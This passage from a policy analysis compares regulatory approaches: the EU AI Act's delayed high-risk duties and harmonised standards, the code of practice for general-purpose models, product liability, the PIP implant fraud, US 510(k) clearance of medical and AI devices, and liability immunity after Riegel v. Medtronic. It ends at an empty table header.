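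EN 18286 seems not to have taken the shortcut, since its catalogue entry records a formal approval vote that closed on 11 June 2026. CEN and CENELEC called the October measures exceptional and temporary, but CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process* sets out a similar option, available for standards in general from early 2027, to publish directly after a positive enquiry. The conditions are stricter, because the committee must first have considered every comment and agreed to make no technical changes.

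### How missing standards became the case for delay

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, and the Commission had wanted the standards by April 2025. When it became clear that the standards would be late, companies argued that they could not prepare. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, signed an open letter asking the EU to "stop the clock" for two years. They complained of unclear and overlapping rules. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause.

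In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties until standards and other guidance were available, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Once the Commission confirmed that they were, companies would have had six months to comply for stand-alone systems and twelve for AI built into regulated products. Without that confirmation, the duties would have started on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

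Lawmakers dropped the moving date and kept the two fixed ones. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and member states' governments agreed on 29 June (Council of the European Union, 2026). The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites late standards and delays in setting up national authorities and arrangements for assessing products as reasons for the change. It says these had together made compliance more burdensome than expected.

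National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) points out that the regulation kept the rules for general-purpose models on schedule and that most transparency duties still began in August 2026. The regulation also banned AI systems designed to create child sexual abuse material or certain kinds of intimate imagery, from 2 December 2026.

### Did the delay help?

The amendment had mixed effects on legal certainty. Lawmakers improved on the Commission's proposal by setting two fixed dates, which are easier to plan around than a date that depends on when a committee finishes its work. But the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. Until shortly before then, a company had to choose between spending money on duties that might not apply and risking a breach if they did. Companies that waited saved money compared with those that paid early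 to be ready on time. A manager who remembers this may also put off preparing for the December 2027 deadline.

The delay did less for safety. Waiting for better information can be worthwhile when a rule is hard to reverse, but the EU had already made the rule and was waiting mainly for instructions on how to show compliance. Companies could have complied without them. The draft of EN 18286 notes that the Act's essential requirements support assessment "even in the absence of harmonized standards". Without a standard to follow, a company would have had to justify its own methods, which costs more and carries more legal risk but may also make the company think harder about its product.

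The Act also generally exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless the provider later changes their design significantly. Moving the date from August 2026 to December 2027 therefore gives hiring tools and credit-scoring systems another sixteen months to enter the market under this exemption, and some of them will stay in use for years. Public authorities that use such systems must still bring them into compliance, but by a later deadline.

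The strongest argument for the delay is that poor instructions can do harm. If thousands of companies had rushed to buy certificates for management systems that later proved unsuitable, they might have resisted changing them. The extra time could also have let JTC 21 restore the formal vote on its late drafts. The October 2025 shortcut skipped that vote to have the standards ready by the end of 2026, but the duties they were meant for now start a year after that at the earliest, so the original reason for skipping it has largely gone.

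The delay gave companies much more time but only a little more certainty, and it gave the public almost nothing. The EU would have done better to postpone only the duties that depend on technical specifications. Companies do not need a detailed standard to report serious accidents or keep a system's logs, so those duties could have started in 2026, and the information would have helped the people writing the standards.

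### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. No technical standard for these models was ready when these rules began to apply in August 2025, so the Commission arranged for independent experts to write a code of practice. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", whose developers must assess dangers such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over the model.

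Signing the code gives a developer less than following a cited standard would because, as the European Commission explains, only harmonised standards carry a presumption of conformity. Signatories can use the code to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission has said that it will focus on whether they follow it and may consider their commitments when setting fines. A developer that does not sign must show compliance in some other way and should expect more requests for information. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

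Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond what the Act required. The second complaint probably explains the refusal better than the first, because Meta still has to obey the Act, and without the code it has less idea of what the Commission will accept. Meta gave up some certainty to avoid commitments it disliked, whereas businesses in the tax survey said they would pay more for clarity.

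Critics say industry had a strong influence on the code too. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* covers a report in which Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl claim that large technology companies had structural advantages from early in the process and pressed the Commission to weaken the text. The safety chapter still requires more direct evidence about products than EN 18286 does. Developers must evaluate the model itself and, with some exceptions, bring in outside evaluators. But they write their own safety frameworks, which gives them considerable discretion over how much risk to accept.

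The code is also less precise than a checklist. Its eighth commitment, on who within a company is responsible for systemic risk, needed a separate report. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) divides the commitment into four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. It also gives a detailed checklist for allocating them. Such guidance can make an open standard more precise over time without changing the law, and it can draw on practice in other safety-critical industries. A developer could still give all four jobs to people who have no power to stop a release. The code partly guards against this by requiring that these people have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

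The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, when it and national authorities began enforcement (EUbusiness, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*, 2026). It can demand information, evaluate a model, order changes and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. There is still little public record of how it has used these powers. The European AI Board, which brings together national governments, discussed enforcement priorities and recent AI incidents on 17 September, according to a consultant's blog post, *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026). The Commission does not appear to have fined a developer so far. Meta's refusal to sign will look disadvantageous only if the Commission does examine non-signatories more closely.

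### What victims can still claim

A presumption of conformity binds regulators, but it does not settle whether an injured person can recover damages.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, replaces a directive from 1985 and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Manufacturers are strictly liable for defective products, but the injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

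Suppose an AI fall detector fails to notice that an elderly man has collapsed, and he suffers lasting injuries because no help comes. If the manufacturer shows that it followed EN 18286, the court may take this into account but can still find the detector defective. The directive excuses a manufacturer if the defect resulted from complying with a legal requirement. That defence should not apply here, because EN 18286 is voluntary and did not require the company to build a detector that missed falls.

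Breaking the rules has a stronger legal effect than following them. If the man shows that the detector violated a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, the court must presume that it was defective unless the manufacturer rebuts this. Once he has presented a plausible claim, the court can also order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to do so. Records that a provider keeps for its quality management system could therefore help someone who sues it. This gives some safety value to paperwork that would otherwise do little more than satisfy an inspector, but it may also tempt companies to write down less.

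Postponing the high-risk duties takes away some of this help. A victim probably cannot rely on a breach of the AI Act's high-risk requirements until those requirements apply, which is August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, victims can still use other product safety rules and the ordinary test of a defect.

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes, but not discrimination or purely financial losses. A woman wrongly rejected by a hiring tool would have to rely on discrimination or data protection law and, as with any such claim, would first have to find out what happened. A manufacturer can also escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time would not have allowed anyone to discover the defect, though member states may restrict this defence.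 Courts may often have to decide whether a defect could have been discovered in AI systems that behave in ways their developers do not understand.

So companies following EN 18286 still have a reason to take more care than the standard requires, at least where their products can cause physical injury. The reason is weaker for hiring and credit scoring systems, whose providers usually assess their own compliance.

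### What the PIP scandal shows about certificates

A fraud involving breast implants showed the limits of checking a company's procedures. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, sold implants across Europe with the CE mark, which indicates that a product meets EU requirements. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, had assessed the company's quality system and the design of its implants. PIP then filled many of them with cheaper industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, after hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had received PIP implants.

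TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008. It announced every visit in advance, which gave employees time to hide the industrial silicone. During those years it did not examine PIP's business records or order tests of the implants. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her implants removed, argued in court that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved silicone.

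The EU's Court of Justice ruled in Schmitt's case in 2017 that a certifier had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to take all necessary steps once it had evidence that a device might not comply. The court left damages to national law. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim, while a Paris appeal court held TÜV Rheinland liable to other women in 2021. The claims against the certifier mattered because PIP had gone into liquidation, so suing it would have recovered little.

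The fraud shows what an auditor can miss by reading only the documents that a company chooses to present. EU medical device law now requires certifiers to make unannounced visits at least once every five years and to test samples or check production, which would make the same fraud harder. Quality management standards may still be useful, because they are mainly meant to help honest companies avoid mistakes, and we can't infer from one fraud how many mistakes they have prevented.

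An AI company could mislead a certifier in a similar way by documenting one model and selling another, or by testing a hiring tool only on applicants it handles well. In some respects this would be easier to catch than PIP's fraud, because a regulator can send thousands of invented job applications to a hiring tool and compare the results. But PIP had an outside certifier, and most providers of stand-alone high-risk AI systems will have none. National regulators would need to test those systems after release and make unannounced checks, because a company's declaration that it follows EN 18286 cannot reveal fraud that the company left out of its records.

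## Approval by comparison with an older product: medical devices

A technical standard lets a firm know in advance what a regulator will accept. American medical device law often gives firms that knowledge by letting them show that a new device is much like one already on sale. The system is fifty years old, so there is plenty of evidence about what happens when regulators judge new products by comparing them with old ones.

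### The 1976 law

Before 1976, companies needed the FDA's approval to sell a new drug, but generally not to sell a new medical device. A government committee led by Theodore Cooper searched ten years of medical literature and reported in 1970 that devices had injured about 10,000 people, 731 of whom had died. The Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, went on sale in 1971. More than two million American women used it, and it caused serious pelvic infections and several deaths. Congress responded with the Medical Device Amendments of 1976.

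The law puts devices into three classes. Class I covers low-risk products such as toothbrushes, which only have to meet general requirements, such as those for labelling and manufacturing. Class II covers moderate-risk products such as infusion pumps, which may also have to meet requirements written for that type of device. Class III covers high-risk products and those the FDA has not yet classified.

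Class III devices are supposed to go through premarket approval. The maker must give the FDA enough scientific evidence, normally including clinical studies, to provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. The maker must also get approval before changing the design, label or manufacturing.

Most other devices that need a review take a shorter route, named after section 510(k) of the underlying statute. As FDA's *Effective Date of Requirement for Premarket Approval* (2016) explains, a new device falls into class III automatically unless the agency reclassifies it or finds it "substantially equivalent" to a suitable device already on the market, called its predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. It must also have the same technology, or its maker must show that the differences raise no new kinds of safety question and that the device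 is as safe and effective as the predicate.

Congress also let devices that were on sale before 28 May 1976 stay on the market, including high-risk ones, until the FDA called for approval applications for each type. In the meantime, new devices equivalent to these could use the 510(k) route. This route was fair to competitors, because without it a company could have kept selling an old implant while a rival with a near copy had to run clinical trials.

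### Why firms value the comparison

A company using the 510(k) route can look up its predicate to see roughly what evidence the FDA accepted last time. It usually needs laboratory tests but no clinical trial. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform* reports that the FDA cleared 90 percent of the 13,199 510(k) submissions for class I and II devices that it reviewed between 2003 and 2007.

The 510(k) route is also much cheaper. Makower, Meer and Denend surveyed manufacturers in 2010, with support from industry groups, and put the average cost of bringing a device to market at about $31 million through 510(k) and $94 million through full approval. Some of that gap exists because high-risk devices cost more to develop. However, full approval protects the maker from many lawsuits that a 510(k) clearance does not block.

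These savings can steer firms away from safer designs. Suppose a company can bring a familiar design to market for $31 million, while a safer but unfamiliar one needs full approval and would cost $94 million. The company will choose the safer design only if it expects to earn at least $63 million more from it. Since 1997 the FDA has offered a middle route, called De Novo, for low- and moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. Stern found that pioneers of high-risk devices also tend to wait longer for approval than later entrants.

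### How an old judgment travels

A 510(k) clearance means that the FDA thinks a device is about as safe as its predicate. If the agency cleared the predicate by comparing it with a still older device, its judgment depends on that device too, and so on back to a product sold before 1976. The FDA may never have examined evidence on whether that product was safe.

These chains can be long. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examined meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. The typical mesh cited one predicate directly but had 33 ancestors, spread over an average of seven generations, and one mesh had 165 ancestors.

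Small changes can add up, a problem that critics call "predicate creep". Suppose 3 percent of patients with the original implant need another operation within five years, and each new generation raises that rate by a tenth. The second device's rate is 3.3 percent, close to the original's, but after seven new generations the rate is almost 6 percent. By the usual statistical standards, a trial would need more than 50,000 patients in each group to reliably detect one of these steps, but only about 800 in each to detect the difference between the first device and the last. Comparing each device only with its immediate predecessor therefore makes a gradual decline very hard to detect.

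The law does not require a new device to be better than its predicate, and the comparison means little if the predicate was bad. A company may cite a predicate that its maker has recalled, unless the FDA formally removed it from the market or a court found that it broke the law. A chain of devices can still improve steadily, because engineers usually try to make the next device better and surgeons stop buying products that fail.

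### Metal-on-metal hips

Surgeons tried hip implants with a metal ball in a metal socket in the 1950s and 1960s, without success. *Precaution, governance and the failure of medical implants* (Wienroth, McCormack and Joyce, 2014) describes how designers returned to the idea in the 1990s, hoping that better manufacturing would produce a joint durable enough for young, active patients. One such implant, the Birmingham Hip Resurfacing, caps the thigh bone instead of replacing its top. In an encouraging early result, surgeons had to redo only one of 440 of these implants over an average of 3.3 years.

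DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, introduced its own version, the ASR, in 2003. The FDA did not approve the resurfacing model, but DePuy's total hip replacement, the ASR XL, reached American patients through 510(k). Metal-on-metal hips were in class III, but the FDA had not yet required approval applications for them.

DePuy Orthopaedics' *510(k) Summary* (2005) cites three predicates: a metal-on-metal cup that DePuy already sold, a metal hip system from Wright Medical, and an older set of DePuy heads and sleeves. The FDA took almost 17 months to clear the device. In 2008 DePuy asked to add larger sizes, citing seven predicates that included its own 2005 clearance. The FDA cleared them in less than three months, and DePuy provided no clinical data, according to Innolitics' *DEPUY ASR XL MODULAR ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM (K080991)*.

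Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the chain to its beginning in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013). They found 95 devices going back more than five decades. RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013) reports that the chain began with three metal hips from before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, Ring and Sivash. Their makers had discontinued all three long before, because patients needed repeat surgery much more often than with other hips. The ASR XL also combined features that had appeared in separate predicates but never together.

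Patients soon needed repeat operations, called revisions. In 2009 the joint registry for England and Wales reported that surgeons had revised 7.5 percent of ASR resurfacing hips within three years, more than twice the British benchmark of about 1 percent a year. By 2010 the five-year figure for the ASR XL was about 13 percent, over four times the rate for all hip replacements. The share revised kept rising, and *Ten-year outcomes following a cohort of ASR XL total hip arthroplasties* reports that surgeons had revised 54.9 percent of one group of 122 hips by 11.1 years. About 93,000 patients worldwide received one of the two versions before the recall. DePuy first responded to the high revision rates by advising surgeons to change their technique. It has never accepted that the hip was defective, but at the end of 2013 Johnson & Johnson offered about $2.47 billion to settle some 8,000 American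 claims.

The laboratory tests submitted for clearance had also predicted less wear than researchers found when they examined more than 2,000 failed metal-on-metal hips from several manufacturers, according to FDA's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants*. Larger heads, which DePuy had added in 2008, were among the features associated with greater wear. A company that ran these tests in good faith would still have learned too little about how its hip would perform in a patient. The FDA has since helped develop harsher tests.

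A clinical trial would probably have exposed the problem. With 200 patients in each group, about 26 would have needed a revision within five years with an ASR XL, against about 6 with an ordinary hip. The difference might have appeared sooner, since Ardaugh and her co-authors point out that the Australian registry's figures showed one after nine months. Patients would have lost little by waiting, because conventional hips worked well. The case for a trial would be weaker for a device that treats an otherwise fatal condition.

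### An exemption without an end date

Congress had meant the 510(k) route to be temporary for high-risk devices. For metal-on-metal hips it lasted forty years.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1976 | Congress lets older high-risk devices and their equivalents avoid full approval until the FDA calls for applications |
| 1990 | Congress directs the FDA to set a schedule for finishing the job |
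| August 2001 | An FDA advisory panel recommends keeping metal-on-metal hips in class III |
| August 2005 | The FDA clears the first ASR total hip through 510(k) |
| 2007 | Australia's joint registry reports high revision rates for the ASR |
| July 2008 | The FDA clears larger sizes |
| End of 2009 | DePuy withdraws the ASR in Australia |
| August 2010 | DePuy recalls both versions worldwide |
| January 2013 | The FDA proposes requiring full approval for metal-on-metal total hips |
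| May 2016 | The requirement takes effect |

In 2001 the panel said there was too little information about metal hips to write adequate requirements for a lower class. That was a good reason to require clinical evidence, but the FDA took more than eleven years to propose requiring it. Other devices were in the same position, and at the end of 2012 manufacturers could still use 510(k) for 19 types of class III device.

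The exemption from full approval was to last until the FDA acted, so every delay favoured the manufacturers. Congress could have reversed this with a sunset clause that required full approval from a fixed date unless the FDA moved a device into a lower class. When the FDA finally required approval for metal-on-metal total hip replacements, manufacturers had to stop selling them until they had it, and the FDA lists no approved ones on the American market.

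### The Institute of Medicine's verdict

The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the US government on health, to review the 510(k) route. Its July 2011 report, *Medical Devices and the Public's Health*, concluded that the route could not reliably screen moderate-risk devices for safety and effectiveness as long as the law required only substantial equivalence. It recommended replacing the route with a system that combined review before sale with better monitoring afterwards. The report did not conclude that cleared devices were generally dangerous.

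Jeffrey Shuren, then head of the FDA's device centre, replied that the agency should keep the 510(k) process but was open to improving it. AdvaMed, the main industry group, objected that the Institute wanted to replace a familiar system with an untried one. This is a fair point about cost, since thousands of devices differ only slightly from products with a long safety record. But it does not answer the Institute's main criticism, which is that comparing a device with its predicate cannot show that the device is safe unless someone has separately established that the predicate is safe.

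Congress kept approval by comparison. A 2012 law made it easier for the FDA to require full approval for the remaining high-risk devices, but Edward Markey's bill to reform the use of flawed predicates failed.

### What recalls can and cannot show

*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023), by Kushal Kadakia and colleagues, tested whether devices are more likely to be recalled if their predicates were. It started with all 156 devices cleared through 510(k) that were subject to a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. Class I is the FDA's most serious recall category, for products likely to cause serious harm or death. The researchers could identify the predicates of 127 of these devices, and 56 of the 127 (44 percent) had cited a predicate that also had a Class I recall.

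Devices that had cited recalled predicates were 6.4 times as likely to have a later Class I recall as a matched group without recalled predicates (95 percent confidence interval, 3.6 to 11.4). Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

The cause is much less clear. A new device may inherit a flaw from its predicate, but it may also come from the same badly run factory or belong to a type of product that often goes wrong. Suppose a company makes faulty infusion pumps because it checks its components badly. It cites each pump as the predicate for the next, and the FDA recalls them all. Forbidding the company to cite its old pumps would not improve its checks. Matching can reduce such differences between the groups but can't remove them all.

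The FDA replied by comparing fewer than 150 recalls in five years with the more than 120,000 devices that had gone through the pathway, according to *An FDA pathway to clear medical devices puts patients at risk* (Herper, 2023). This comparison understates the risk because it counts recalls over only five years but clearances over a much longer period. A single recall can also cover thousands of units.

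A second study, led by Alexander Everhart, examined more than 35,000 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018. According to the University of Minnesota's *Research Brief*, devices that cited three or more predicates with an ongoing recall were about 81 percent more likely to be recalled than devices that cited none. Devices that cited newer predicates also had more recalls, perhaps because there had been less time to discover those predicates' faults. This complicates a reform the FDA considered in 2018, which was to push companies towards newer predicates by publishing a list of devices cleared against predicates more than ten years old.

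Recall rates also do not show that full approval works better than 510(k) clearance. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin et al., 2021) found that 32 percent of fully approved devices had a recall within nine years, against 12.6 percent of those cleared through 510(k). The obvious explanation is that full approval is for riskier products. A recall can also be a correction rather than a withdrawal, and a company that monitors its products well may find more to correct.

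### AI devices and their predicates

According to IntuitionLabs, the FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices had 1,614 entries on 5 September 2026, and 96.2 percent of them had a 510(k) number. Another 40 came through De Novo and 21 through full approval. Most of the listed devices are for radiology, such as software that marks suspicious areas on a scan.

The comparison is harder to make for software that learns from data. Two hip implants may share a shape and an alloy, but two programs that read chest X-rays may have learned from different patients and make different mistakes. Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) traced the predicates of AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021 and found that more than a third had an immediate predicate without AI. In radiology, the AI's task often changed from one device to the next in the chain of predicates. For example, a program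 that measures an organ might serve as the predicate for one that looks for disease in it, though a mistake in diagnosis may do much more harm.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records. Sixty devices, or 6.3 percent, had a total of 182 recalls, most commonly because of errors in diagnosis or measurement. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjusting for the type of company, the medical specialty and when the FDA cleared the device. Clinical validation included tests on existing patient data as well as trials with new patients.

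About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about twice the share for 510(k) devices in general. This compares the timing of recalls, not how likely a device is to be recalled. Many AI devices are also too new to have had a late recall, which pushes up the early share. Publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the devices but accounted for 92 percent of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investor pressure may lead these companies to launch too soon, but large companies also tend to have more customers who can report faults.

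The US health department said it could not confirm the study's numbers, according to Healthcare Brew (2025). *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Fraser and Caiani, 2026), a later study of 903 devices, 43 of which were recalled, found a weaker link. Devices with missing information about clinical studies were recalled at 1.39 times the rate of devices with published studies, but the plausible range ran from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes no effect. Together the two studies give a reason to demand more clinical evidence, but they do not show how many recalls it would prevent.

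### Approving changes in advance

AI devices pose another problem for a system built around fixed products. A program can get worse when a hospital buys a new scanner or treats different patients, and retraining may fix this. But a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission, so a company may leave a mediocre program alone to avoid months of review.

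Congress addressed this in December 2022 by giving the FDA explicit power to approve predetermined change control plans. A maker describes future updates in its original application and, if the FDA agrees, can release them later without another submission. The FDA published final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024 and an updated version in August 2025.

Under the guidance, a plan has three parts. The first lists the specific changes the maker intends to make. The second describes how the maker will collect data, retrain the program, and test and release each change, and it sets the results each change must achieve. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together. The device must keep its intended use, and the maker cannot release an update that fails the agreed tests.

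For example, a company might sell software that finds 95 percent of collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its plan could allow retraining on images from new scanners, as long as the software still found at least 95 percent on a separate set of images and raised no more false alarms than before. The company could not use the plan to start detecting lung cancer.

The FDA had already accepted such a plan before Congress acted. In February 2020 it authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA reviewed it through the De Novo pathway because it had no suitable predicate, and the maker's submission included a plan for future changes. FDA database entries now record whether a 510(k) clearance comes with an authorised plan, so researchers can identify these devices. They will find it harder to learn how each update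 affected patients, because companies do not have to publish all their test results.

These plans give firms certainty about the process for changing a product while still letting them improve it, which is much better than freezing either the software or the list of approved versions. But they work only for changes that the maker can foresee. If doctors discover an unexpected kind of error, the plan may not cover the fix. And if the agreed test measures the wrong thing, as the wear tests for metal hips did, every update can pass the test even if patients are doing worse.

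Small losses in accuracy can add up if a company compares each update only with the version before it. Suppose the rules let each update to the X-ray software find one percentage point fewer collapsed lungs than the previous version. After ten updates, the share it finds could fall from 95 to 85 percent. If the company must compare every update with the version that the FDA authorised, the share cannot fall below 94 percent. The guidance calls for a comparison with the unmodified device, which limits the total loss. The 2022 law also bars companies from using a version updated under a plan as a predicate, so rivals must compare their products with the version that the FDA reviewed.

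Repeated testing also raises the risk that a program will pass by luck. Suppose a retrained program that is no better than the old one has a 5 percent chance of passing a test for improvement. If a company tries twenty such programs and the results are independent, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will pass. Regulators can reduce this risk by limiting attempts or requiring fresh test data, and by checking how updates perform in hospitals.

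Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data. The FDA could do the same with change control plans. A company could update its software freely for, say, three years, and the FDA would renew the plan only if results from patients matched those from the tests.

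## Immunity from lawsuits

Johnson & Johnson offered about $2.47 billion to settle claims over DePuy's metal hip implant because American patients could sue. The FDA had cleared the implant through its 510(k) process. If the agency had granted full premarket approval instead, federal law would probably have blocked most of those claims.

### What a shield removes

An injured patient can recover medical costs, lost wages and compensation for pain from a manufacturer that has no liability shield. A shield leaves those costs with the patient, a health insurer or the taxpayer, and gives the manufacturer less reason to prevent injuries.

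Immunity also removes a source of evidence. In American lawsuits, a pretrial process called discovery lets each side demand the other's internal documents and question its employees under oath. Opponents of immunity argue that discovery can reveal information that a manufacturer withheld from the FDA, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* (2012). Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, add that such evidence can help regulators revise their approval criteria, which helps patients who never sued. But companies often settle on condition that the documents stay confidential. When federal courts group similar cases before one judge, nearly 96 percent end in settlement or dismissal at that stage.

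The third loss is a firm's incentive to act when it discovers a new danger. Suppose a company has sold an implant that will cause another $40 million of injuries, and its engineers discover that a $5 million repair program would cut this to $10 million. The program would save the company $30 million in damages if it had to pay for the injuries, but would protect only its reputation if it were immune. During argument in *Riegel v. Medtronic*, the Supreme Court's main case on the subject, the justices discussed a manufacturer that finds a danger the FDA doesn't yet know about. Supporters of immunity reply that market pressure will make companies improve their products. That is plausible where buyers can see the danger, but in the implant example only the company knows about it.

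Liability can also discourage companies from fixing their products. Galasso and Luo note that a redesign may serve as evidence that the original product was defective, so lawyers advise companies to be careful about changing a product during a lawsuit. Lawmakers can address this without granting immunity if they bar claimants from using a later improvement as proof of an earlier fault. Many American courts already apply some version of that rule.

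### Why lawmakers grant shields

Supporters of shields say that a jury should not repeat an expert agency's work. Suppose one heart device saves 100 of every 1,000 patients and kills 5, while another saves 80 and kills 2. The first device kills more people but is better overall, because it saves a net 95 lives rather than 78. A jury hears from the family of someone who died but not from the extra patients who lived, so it may decide that the company should have sold the second device. Juries in different states may also disagree about the same design, which denies firms the uniformity they want.

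Lawsuits can also drive useful products off the market. Several American vaccine makers stopped production in the 1970s and 1980s, when the damages they faced were large compared with what they could earn from a vaccine. Congress responded in 1986 by creating a fund, financed by a tax on each dose, that compensates injured people without requiring them to prove fault. Suppliers can be even more exposed. After a maker of jaw implants went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the raw material. Galasso and Luo found in earlier research that large material suppliers then withdrew from the market for permanent implants, and innovation in those implants fell sharply.

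Some losses may also be too uncertain to insure. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. A small company that cannot buy insurance may decide not to sell a product, even if the product would do far more good than harm.

These arguments are good reasons for some shields. The vaccine fund replaced lawsuits with another way of paying victims, and the argument about duplicate review applies only when an agency has reviewed the product. No American law requires an agency to approve a frontier AI model before release the way the FDA approves an implant. A shield for frontier developers would therefore prevent juries from reviewing decisions that no regulator had reviewed.

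### The *Riegel* decision

In 1996 a balloon catheter burst while a doctor was using it to widen Charles Riegel's blocked coronary artery. The doctor had inflated it beyond the pressure stated on its label. Riegel and his wife sued the manufacturer, Medtronic, arguing that the catheter's design and label were defective. The FDA had given the catheter full premarket approval.

The Supreme Court ruled for Medtronic by eight votes to one in 2008. The 1976 device law bars states from imposing requirements "different from, or in addition to" federal ones, and the Court held that a jury verdict under state law could be such a requirement. The ruling blocks most claims that a fully approved device had a bad design or an inadequate warning. Patients can still sue if the manufacturer broke FDA rules and state law provides a remedy. The Congressional Research Service reports that lower courts have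 disagreed about which claims fit this exception, especially claims about manufacturing defects. Members of Congress introduced three bills in 2009 and 2010 to reverse the decision, but none became law.

Devices cleared through 510(k) did not gain this immunity. The Court had held in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that a finding of substantial equivalence did not impose the kind of specific federal safety requirement that would displace state law. *Riegel* therefore changed liability for fully approved devices but left it much the same for 510(k) devices, which belong to the same industry and have the same regulator. Researchers can compare the two groups before and after 2008, though fully approved devices tend to be riskier and more expensive to develop.

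### How firms and doctors responded

Gentry and McMichael (2020), in *Responses to Liability Immunization*, compared product categories with a high risk of harm to those with a low risk. Immunity should matter more to companies in high-risk categories because they have more to lose from lawsuits. After *Riegel*, approvals in the high-risk categories rose relative to the low-risk ones.

The increase could be good or bad for patients. Fear of lawsuits may have been holding back valuable devices, or companies may have become willing to sell dangerous devices that they had previously expected to lead to expensive lawsuits. Counting approvals cannot distinguish between these explanations. Gentry and McMichael also found that doctors changed how they treated patients with devices, which is consistent with some liability moving from manufacturers to doctors. An injured patient who can no longer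 sue the manufacturer may sue the doctor instead. That risk may make doctors choose and use devices more carefully, but it cannot lead to safer designs in the same way because doctors do not design the devices.

Galasso and Luo followed 45 leading device companies from 1995 to 2020. Sixteen of them faced large groups of federal lawsuits, totaling more than 215,000 individual cases. The researchers compared each company's FDA applications in a product category during litigation with its applications in other years and with applications in categories without litigation. Outside periods of litigation, a company in an affected category had a 37 percent chance of filing at least one application in a given year. During litigation, the chance fell to about 22 percent, a drop of roughly 40 percent.

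Rival companies in the same category also filed fewer applications, though their decline was smaller. The effect did not spread to other types of device, patent filings did not fall, and applications recovered within about two years after the lawsuits ended. But the typical litigation lasted around seven years, which is a long time for patients to wait for a better product. Some of that delay was probably unrelated to engineering, since the slowdown lasted as long as the lawsuits, whether they were short or long.

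After *Riegel*, the likelihood that a fully approved device faced active litigation fell by about three percentage points relative to high-risk 510(k) devices. The remaining lawsuits no longer had a detectable effect on new products, perhaps because more of them concerned manufacturing errors rather than designs.

The study also found signs that litigation makes devices safer. Of the problems that users and manufacturers later reported with a company's devices, the share involving injury or death was 21 percentage points lower for devices introduced during litigation, and 47 points lower for devices introduced afterwards, than for those introduced before it. Companies also filed relatively more patents on safety features during the lawsuits. Galasso and Luo had no data on how many patients used each device, so they could not calculate injury rates. Doctors may also have stopped using devices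 from a notorious category on their sickest patients, which would make later devices look safer than they were.

They also found that reports of device problems made lawsuits more likely when they were public, but not when the FDA kept them in a database that the public could not see. That database took in about 5.8 million reports between 1999 and 2019. A law that lets companies keep accident reports secret can therefore protect them from lawsuits even if it never mentions liability.

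### When firms lost protection

In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) studied what happened when the FDA moved whole types of device into a lower risk class, comparing each reclassified type with similar types whose class had not changed. Some of these reclassifications also exposed manufacturers to more lawsuits. Until the mid-1990s, courts often treated a 510(k) clearance as a defence against state claims, so a company whose product no longer needed clearance could lose that defence.

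| Change in class | What happened to review before sale | Exposure to lawsuits | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|---|
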